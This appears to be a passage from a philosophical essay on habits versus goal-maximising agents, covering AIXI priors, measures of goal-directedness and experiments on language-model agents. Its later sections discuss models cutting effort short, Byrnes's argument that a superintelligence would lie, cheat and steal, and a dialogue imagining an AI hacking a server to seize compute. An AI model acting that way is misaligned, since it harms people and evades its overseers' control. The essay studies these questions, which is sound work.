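Although a maximiser with limited time would want habits, this doesn't show that anyone with habits is a maximiser. Animals had habits and reflexes long before any of them could compare distant consequences. Some habits also persist after they stop being useful, even when the agent has the relevant information, as with the overtrained rats. People do give up some customs when they see no point in them, but that doesn't mean they would give up every such custom. Owens's Sarah, for example, tells the truth even when she sees nothing good in doing so.

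Thorstad gives an example of a good shortcut that leads to a bad choice. A traveller looks for a hotel that costs less than $150, is within five miles of her conference, has at least three stars and offers breakfast. She checks one hotel at a time and books the first that meets all four conditions. This is *satisficing*, or looking for an option that is good enough. It saves effort, but she may turn down an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, then book a barely adequate one near the top of her price range.

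Many theorists would call the traveller's booking rational because she searched in a rational way. Thorstad prefers to judge the search and the booking separately, so the traveller can search in the best way and still book the wrong room. The same distinction explains why she isn't a pure maximiser. She may have chosen her search rule by comparing its expected results with those of other rules, but she doesn't compare the rooms that way when she books one.

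Like Bratman's planners, she needs some habits that she follows without checking, so she won't always notice when the rule stops being worthwhile. She therefore wouldn't count as a maximiser even under a looser definition that only required her to drop the rule whenever that happened.

It also matters where the habits came from. If she chose them herself, she is at least acting on her own earlier comparison of outcomes when she follows them. If a designer chose them, the designer did the maximising. A thermostat is not a maximiser, even if an engineer compared a thousand thermostats before choosing it. If the habits evolved, nobody compared expected outcomes at all, because natural selection preserves what has worked and involves no prediction of what will work next.

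### A prior that works like a habit

Even AIXI needs a *prior*, the weight each hypothesis starts with, which its rule of maximising does not supply. These weights depend on the lengths of programs, which vary with the language the programs are written in. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a suitable prior can make AIXI follow almost any fixed policy.

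For any policy that a computer could carry out, one can define a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from it, the agent earns no reward from then on. The prior gives this world a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture of worlds a weight of *ε*/2, where *ε* is a small number. While AIXI follows the policy, both make the same predictions, so no observation can lower this world's share of the total weight, which stays at 1/(1 + *ε*).

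Rewards run from 0 to 1, and Leike and Hutter measure future reward as a weighted average on the same scale. If *ε* is 0.01, AIXI is about 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell, so it expects disobedience to earn at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. It will obey the policy as long as it expects obedience to earn more than 0.01, however much better it might do by experimenting. In one of their examples, the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly. AIXI obeys and earns an average reward of 1/3, though it could get half the bits right by guessing at random.

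From the outside, this AIXI looks like a creature of habit. Unlike the habit robot, it obeys out of something like fear, and it would try something else if its expected reward dropped close to zero. An agent with habits but no values would carry on regardless. But as long as the policy earns a little reward, an observer could not tell from AIXI's behaviour which kind of agent it was.

A built-in disposition can therefore take the form of a belief. Evolution could give a maximiser the same interest in the salt lever that the salt-starved rats showed by shaping its prior, without adding a separate drive. An agent without drives or habits would still have dispositions, because it would have to start with some expectations.

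Leike and Hutter call such priors unnatural, but they have no general way to exclude them. One idea is to allow only languages that can easily imitate an ordinary one. With *ε* at 0.01, however, a program from the ordinary language needs only about seven extra bits to run in the biased one. Translating the other way takes more bits because it requires a description of the policy, but a simple policy has a short description. Someone would also have to choose the ordinary language.

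Extra exploration would help AIXI escape a bad prior. But one agent designed to explore enough has to take actions that it expects to be dangerous or to lose it a lot of reward. If the world actually contained hell, the cautious AIXI would do better than this agent.

### Why anything can count as a maximiser

AIXI's reward comes from its environment, so its designer can't make it value repetition for its own sake without changing that environment. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to agents that assign a value to each possible history of actions and observations. This lets them consider how an agent should value a history that breaks off, which some researchers interpret as the agent's death. But because a history includes the agent's own actions, any behaviour is optimal under some assignment of values.

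For any policy, we can define a function *U* that is 1 for a history in which every action follows the policy and 0 for any other history. An agent that follows the policy gets the maximum, so it can be described as maximising *U*. In this sense, the habit robot maximises the value of moving as it did before in similar states, and the driver maximises the value of taking her usual road. *Consequentialists*, a blog post on what makes something an agent, points out that even a rock can be described as maximising the value of doing exactly what it did.

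If every possible behaviour maximises something, calling an agent a maximiser helps us predict what it will do only if we restrict what it may value. The definition of a pure maximiser does this by describing outcomes without mentioning whether the agent has acted consistently with its past. *Consequentialists* suggests another restriction, which is to count something as an agent only to the extent that a *simple* set of values predicts its behaviour. No simple set of goals predicts a rock's behaviour better than ordinary physics does. A rock does not act as if it wants money, for example, since it will not hold on to a $100 bill that someone puts on top of it.

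The second restriction depends on what counts as simple, which again varies with the language. The post accepts this and replies that other useful theories also rely on a reasonable starting point. That reply is fair for rocks, which nobody seriously thinks have goals, but it is less convincing for habits. "Do what you did last time" is a very simple rule, so a set of values that rewards following it need not be much more complicated.

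Restricting an agent's values isn't enough either. Leike and Hutter's AIXI values only reward, but its odd beliefs lead it to follow a fixed policy. To learn anything from the claim that an agent maximises, we also have to say what it believes, or at least how it learns from evidence.

Once we have specified both, an experiment can prove the claim wrong. Suppose someone says that a rat presses a lever to get food it likes, and that it learns from experience what the lever does and how the food tastes. This was false of Adams's overtrained rats, which kept pressing. One could save the claim by adding that they had come to value pressing for its own sake, but if they had stopped, one could just as easily have said that they valued only the food.

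## Language-model agents, between trained response and pursuit of goals

Outcome devaluation can show whether a rat is working for food or pressing a lever out of habit. Computer scientists have devised similar tests for machines and have begun experimenting on *language-model agents*. A language model writes a likely continuation of a text. It becomes an agent of sorts when another program carries out the actions it writes and reports the results back. The model has learned from an enormous number of examples, so it might be pursuing the goal in its instructions or just producing responses that worked in training.

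### Changing what an action does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, count a system as an agent if it would change how it acts if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

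Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. It ends up on the side it heads for 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so if the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If the mouse heads left, it has a 30% chance of getting the cheese. Now suppose the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left most of the time, or leaves the cheese alone and makes the ice so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time. Either change makes heading left the better choice, with a 70% chance of success. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the change will switch sides. Moving the cheese changes the value of ending up on the right, much as devaluation changes the value of a pellet. Changing the ice changes where the mouse is likely to end up when it heads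 right, as contingency degradation changes what an action leads to.

A mouse with a fixed habit would keep heading right, and a well-informed pure maximiser would switch immediately. But Kenton and colleagues let the mouse discover the change through repeated trials, so an animal with only stored values would also switch after enough disappointments. Adams's test was stricter because it gave the rats no pellets.

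Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on where one draws its boundary. A thermostat would not adapt if its heater started cooling the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only when they include the process that created it. They say much the same about programs trained by reinforcement learning. Such a program's policy is usually frozen after training, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

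Language models are harder to classify because a model can stay the same after training and still respond to a change it reads about in its instructions. Only an experiment can show whether a particular model does so reliably.

### Which description fits better

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They describe a triangle moving around a grid in two ways. As a *device*, it follows a list of responses, such as turning right whenever it faces a wall. As an *agent*, it has the goal of reaching one of four coloured balloons and mostly takes the shortest route there. They calculate the probability of the triangle's path under each description, averaging over the possible lists of responses or the possible goals. If both descriptions are considered equally probable beforehand, the ratio of these two probabilities gives the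 odds of one description against the other.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then turned towards another | Agent | About 700 trillion to 1 |
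| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

An agent can therefore be inefficient or change its mind. But the fourth result depends on letting the agent switch goals. If the agent had to keep the same goal throughout, the device description would fit better.

A creature with simple habits would be classified as a device, but one with complicated habits might not. Orseau and colleagues mention the part of the go program AlphaGo that chooses a move without looking ahead. It only reacts to the current position, yet "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its parameters.

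MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. They assume that an agent with a goal chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(*β* × *EU*), where *EU* is the action's expected value and *β* measures how consistently the agent picks the better option. They set *β* to fit the behaviour as closely as possible, so that a clumsy agent can still get some credit. For a single choice between *n* options, the score is

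*G* = average of log *P*(action | goal) − log(1/*n*).

Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time and away from it 20% of the time. The best-fitting prediction gives the same percentages, and the average logarithm of the probabilities it assigns to the mouse's choices is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing averages log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour can be predicted just as well from the goal.

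A pure maximiser gets the top score whenever one option is better than all the others. An agent that acts from habit can get the same score if its habits happen to serve the goal. A mouse that always follows the smell of cheese out of habit will score 0.69 for pursuing cheese even after we have made it dislike cheese. MacDermott and colleagues recognise that their score describes only the situations in which they observe the behaviour. To detect the habit, we would have to change the situation until the habit and the goal led to different actions.

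They also warn against measuring how strongly a language model is directed towards the text it writes, since even a rock is perfectly directed towards its own behaviour. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for a measure that is easier to compute. They ask whether a way of acting is close to the best one for many *sparse* reward functions, which reward only a few situations.

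### Models that stop measuring too soon

A system can fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these explanations. Their score is

*GD* = (*R* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (*R*\* − *R*<sub>0</sub>),

where *R* is how well the model does on average, *R*<sub>0</sub> is how well random choices do, and *R*\* is how well the model would do if it used its abilities fully. If random choices produced a tower 15 cm high, full use of the model's abilities would produce one of 18 cm, and the model actually built one of 17 cm, it would score 2/3.

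In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower using two blocks from a set of three, four or five. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were typically off by about 10%. To estimate *R*\*, the researchers first asked the model only to find the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated what it would have built if it had measured as carefully in the larger task.

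The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Every model measured blocks fewer times when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and carried on without doing so. The length of the text the models had to keep track of did not explain the drop.

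Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks, and their ranking was fairly similar across tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Both scored very highly on planning and building two towers of equal height, even though one action in five went wrong at random and the program sometimes interrupted them with passages from Wikipedia. The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, and much more capable models have since appeared, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

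The shortfall might look like a habit of giving quick answers, but Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers may instead have trained the models to be brief and finish promptly, which could conflict with measuring carefully. They compare this to an animal that saves energy while pursuing food. Their other tests don't settle the matter either. They counted how many measurements a model took when it could stop at any time, but a model that measures a block a hundred times may be diligent or stuck repeating itself. They acknowledge that this test cannot separate habitual from deliberate behaviour.

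They also ran a test similar to a devaluation test. When they told Gemini 2.0 Flash that its answer didn't matter, it did worse, and when they told it to "really go for it", it did better, though still not as well as its abilities allowed. Its effort depended partly on what it was told about the value of the result, which counts against a completely fixed routine. But the model could also have learned from human writing that people put in less effort when nobody cares about the answer, which is probably how Leibo and colleagues would explain it.

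### A key that opens nothing

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for behaviour that the goal could not explain. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI has released for anyone to run, on mazes written as text. The model could see the whole maze and moved one square at a time. In some mazes, it had to fetch a key to open a locked door that blocked the way, and it succeeded every time.

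The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. It made the best move about 97% of the time, but 75% of its other moves took it towards the key. In another maze, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. A pure maximiser could break a tie this way, so this result matters less than the detours.

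Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training to associate keys with progress in games, and did not always suppress this association when the task made it irrelevant. This resembles the driver who takes her usual road past the shop, but the likeness to habit is an interpretation, because the experiment did not vary how often the model had met keys in training. A cautious agent might also fetch a key in case it proved useful, although this model could see that there was no door. A closer parallel to devaluation would be to tell the model that picking up the key loses it points and check whether it still makes the detour.

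Other results suggest that the model did more than repeat familiar moves. Rotating or reflecting the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly affect its performance. The researchers also trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The probes identified about 70% to 75% of the squares correctly, and their estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were less than two squares off on average. About 83% of the model's moves were the best ones on these reconstructed maps. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map.

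This evidence supports the claim that the model acts on a belief about where the goal is, but doesn't prove it, because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. When the researchers altered the model's activity at a single layer, its choice of moves did not change. They had to alter every layer at once to have an effect.

### Training on cases and training on reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues studied how far the effects of training carry over to new situations. They tested older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, in fictional dilemmas. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its behaviour in separate audits.

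Training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas generalised further, and reduced the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training models on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training them on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how it wants Claude to act and why.

One interpretation is that the narrow training produced something like a habit, tied to the kind of situation the model had practised in, while the broader training gave it reasons it could apply elsewhere. But both methods adjusted the model through training, and advice about many different dilemmas may simply have taught it a response that fits more situations. To show that the model acted on the reasons, researchers would have to change a fact that one of the reasons depends on and see whether the model's behaviour changed too.

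### Doubts about measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system, and someone has to choose that model.

Some of their objections concern odd cases, such as a maze with no cheese, where a mouse searching for cheese and a mouse wandering about do equally well. MacDermott and colleagues would give both mice a score of zero. That seems acceptable if the score measures evidence, because a mouse can want cheese without showing any sign of it when there is none to find.

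Rajcic and Søgaard's question about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer, because several goals often predict the same behaviour equally well. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or just something to fill its stomach. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within a certain time.

Experiments can narrow the possibilities, as devaluation does for rats. For example, one could replace the mouse's cheese with bread. No finite series of experiments would rule out every alternative explanation, but this is true of most scientific explanations, and some are still better than others.

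An agent's goals are also harder to infer when it is responding to other agents. If two mice compete for the same cheese and one heads the wrong way, it may have a poor sense of smell or be bluffing. To work out what it wants, an observer has to consider what it expects the other mouse to do, which depends on what the other mouse expects of it. The calculation soon becomes unmanageable. This is a serious limitation for language-model agents, which often work with people and with one another.

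Orseau and colleagues already accept that their odds depend on the observer's assumptions. Kenton's test depends less on finding a short description, because it is based on what the system would do if the world changed. Someone must still decide which changes to try and what to count as part of the system.

### Ruthless without being perfect

These experiments don't show what much more capable agents will be like. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes, who also wrote about the salt-starved rats, expects that unless someone invents new techniques, an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would lie, cheat and steal whenever this served its goals. It would not care whether anyone lived or died. The post is a conversation with an imaginary optimist, who objects that people and present-day language models give us no reason to expect this.

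Byrnes bases his prediction on how he expects such systems to work. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever brings reward, and planning selects whatever the system predicts will produce the result it is pursuing. Neither gives any weight to a norm or to another person's welfare unless it affects that result. He expects the agent to be ruthless but not a perfect maximiser. It could make mistakes and have many habits, but like a pure maximiser it would keep a promise only for the sake of the consequences.

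One reply is that human morality must have worked better than ruthlessness for creatures with limited brains, or evolution would have made us ruthless. Machines with limited computing power might then develop something similar. Byrnes answers that people also learn through planning and reinforcement, but evolution gave most of them an unusual reward function that makes them care about one another. A learning system doesn't discover its own reward function, so someone would have to design one with the same effect, and nobody yet knows how. He adds that some sociopaths are intelligent and competent, so ability doesn't require kindness.

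The existence of capable sociopaths supports that last claim, but it doesn't show that training will usually produce ruthlessness. A commenter on the post suggests that a language model might keep human-like goals even after a lot of reinforcement learning, because it started by imitating people. The commenter adds that Byrnes doesn't expect this combination of imitation and reinforcement learning to produce superintelligence, or to be safe if it did. Much therefore depends on whether imitation can play the role that Byrnes assigns to the human reward function, and on how much further training can take place before the effects of imitation are lost.

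### Habits that add up to a plan

*Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue, considers whether an agent could pursue goals very well in one area without pursuing them everywhere. Matt, one of its two authors, imagines an AI system that can complete a six-month machine learning research project, setting itself smaller aims, testing its ideas and revising its plans. The system also knows how to break into a server and take over more computer chips, but it doesn't consider doing this because it has learned to do research by the usual methods.

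Matt thinks the system may have learned many separate habits of thought that work well together. It could look several moves ahead in chess, for instance, but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard, without considering how people will react. In familiar areas it would act like a goal-directed agent, even though no part of it would search all its knowledge for ways to reach a goal. He doesn't mean that the system looks for the best plan and then checks it against a list of forbidden actions.

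His co-author replies that original research constantly presents new obstacles. A researcher has to notice what she doesn't know, work out where to find it, and try something else if that fails. A system that had learned to do this across thousands of different problems would probably also do it when it ran short of computing power. Taking over a server might even depart less from its training than the most creative parts of the research would.

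Matt answers that the knowledge a model can use may depend on how the question is asked. For example, some language models could name Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son when given her name. Likewise, a model might have learned how to break into a server, but that knowledge might not come up while it is doing research. The co-author accepts that facts can be hard to retrieve, but thinks general methods of looking for missing knowledge would come up in almost any research problem.

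They also disagree about whether such a system would correct its own habits. Suppose its training has given it a particular style of research, so that it overlooks some good ideas. The co-author expects the system to notice this by reading other people's work, and then to practise thinking differently. Matt expects the style to persist in many cases, because it affects which ideas occur to the system.

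The co-author's argument is strong for obstacles to the research itself, since a system that couldn't get round them would be a poor researcher. It is weaker for habits that don't noticeably get in the way. A person can solve new problems all day and still drive home out of habit, past the shop where they meant to stop. The detours for the useless key support Matt's view a little, because the same model fetched the key perfectly when it needed to. But a system that examined its own failures would have a good chance of finding a habit that repeatedly kept it from its goal.

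### Promoting mathematics mathematically

In *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, February 2026), Grietzer argues that people act rationally by fitting their actions to *practices*, such as mathematics, friendship or art, and that AI systems should do the same. He rejects the idea that rational agents work towards final goals at all. A practice consists of actions, dispositions to act, standards for judging actions, and resources. It holds together because actions that do well by its standards tend to lead to more such actions.

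His main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who lists many qualities that mathematics can have, such as elegance, clarity and rigour. Tao thinks the best work also belongs to a larger story, because it builds on earlier achievements and leads to new ones. Suppose a mathematician finds a proof that uses an old idea in a new way. Others learn the method, prove more theorems with it and get better at recognising promising work. Her proof is good partly because it tends to have these effects, which are themselves more good mathematics rather than a separate product that mathematics exists to deliver.

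Grietzer sums this up as "promote x x-ingly". The mathematician wants mathematics to flourish and tries to achieve this by doing excellent mathematics. She does not threaten referees or forge results, even to promote a theorem she is sure is true. Grietzer cites an argument by the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright that scientists who cared only about spreading the truth would predictably resort to fraud.

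For qualities such as kindness, which apply to everything a person does, he proposes that an agent score each action by adding a value for how kind it is, up to some limit, and a value for the future kindness it is likely to produce, up to a lower limit. Suppose the limits are 10 and 3. The agent would choose an action that scores 8 for present kindness over one that scores 9 if the first scored 2 points more for future kindness. It would never choose an action that scores 4 over one that scores 9, because future kindness can add at most 3 points.

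A pure maximiser could not follow this rule for its own sake, because under the rule the agent's own act matters as well as its consequences. It also could not value a proof for building on earlier work, as Grietzer's mathematician does. She sees past achievements as part of what makes the new one good, while the maximiser would treat them only as evidence about what will work. Unlike someone who merely continues a pattern, as in the theory of Leibo and colleagues, the mathematician can judge that most people in her field are doing poor mathematics.

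A consequentialist can reply that the mathematician does have a goal: for there to be as much good mathematics as possible. She sticks to honest work because fraud would damage the trust mathematics depends on, and because trying to work out how best to influence the whole field would take time she could spend on proofs. On this view, a practice is a set of useful habits that a sensible maximiser would adopt.

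Grietzer answers that "the total amount of good mathematics" has no clear meaning outside the practice of mathematics. He gives the example of someone who wants to maximise good philosophy. If Aristotle's work is among the best there is, this person would have to decide whether to fill the universe with copies of ancient Greece. Any answer seems arbitrary, and a philosopher trying to write a good book doesn't need to settle the question.

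This is a good objection to adding up excellence across whole universes, but most choices don't require that. A department with money for one post can ask which candidate will do more for mathematics without settling how many copies of Euclid would be ideal. The consequentialist needs only rough comparisons between the available options, and Grietzer allows them within a practice.

He defines a consequentialist as someone whose ranking of possible histories depends very little on whether she herself performs a particular act, if everything else stays the same. By this definition, the mathematician is not a consequentialist if she would refuse to forge a result even when nobody would find out and the forgery would help the subject. He doesn't define consequentialism by whether a utility function fits someone's behaviour, because some utility function fits any behaviour.

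Doing excellent mathematics and helping mathematics usually go together, but Grietzer gives an exception. A billionaire promises 100 billion dollars for research if Jacob Lurie, a leading mathematician, does some long division by hand. The division would be worthless as mathematics, yet most mathematicians would surely want him to do it. A consequentialist can easily explain this, and Grietzer could say that raising money belongs to a *support practice*, which supplies what mathematics needs and has its own standards.

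That answer depends heavily on the limits of support practices. An AI mathematician might need to search for papers, run programs and obtain more computing power, and Grietzer asks whether it would still be doing mathematics if it used up the Earth to build computers. He thinks a practice may have natural boundaries but admits they are hard to draw, so he relies on kindness, honesty and similar virtues to govern how an agent pursues everything else. A consequentialist will ask why an agent should have these virtues if not for the good they do. Grietzer can accept that they do good, and even treats this as evidence that they are worth having for their own sake. He denies only that an agent should drop them whenever it calculates it could do more good without them.
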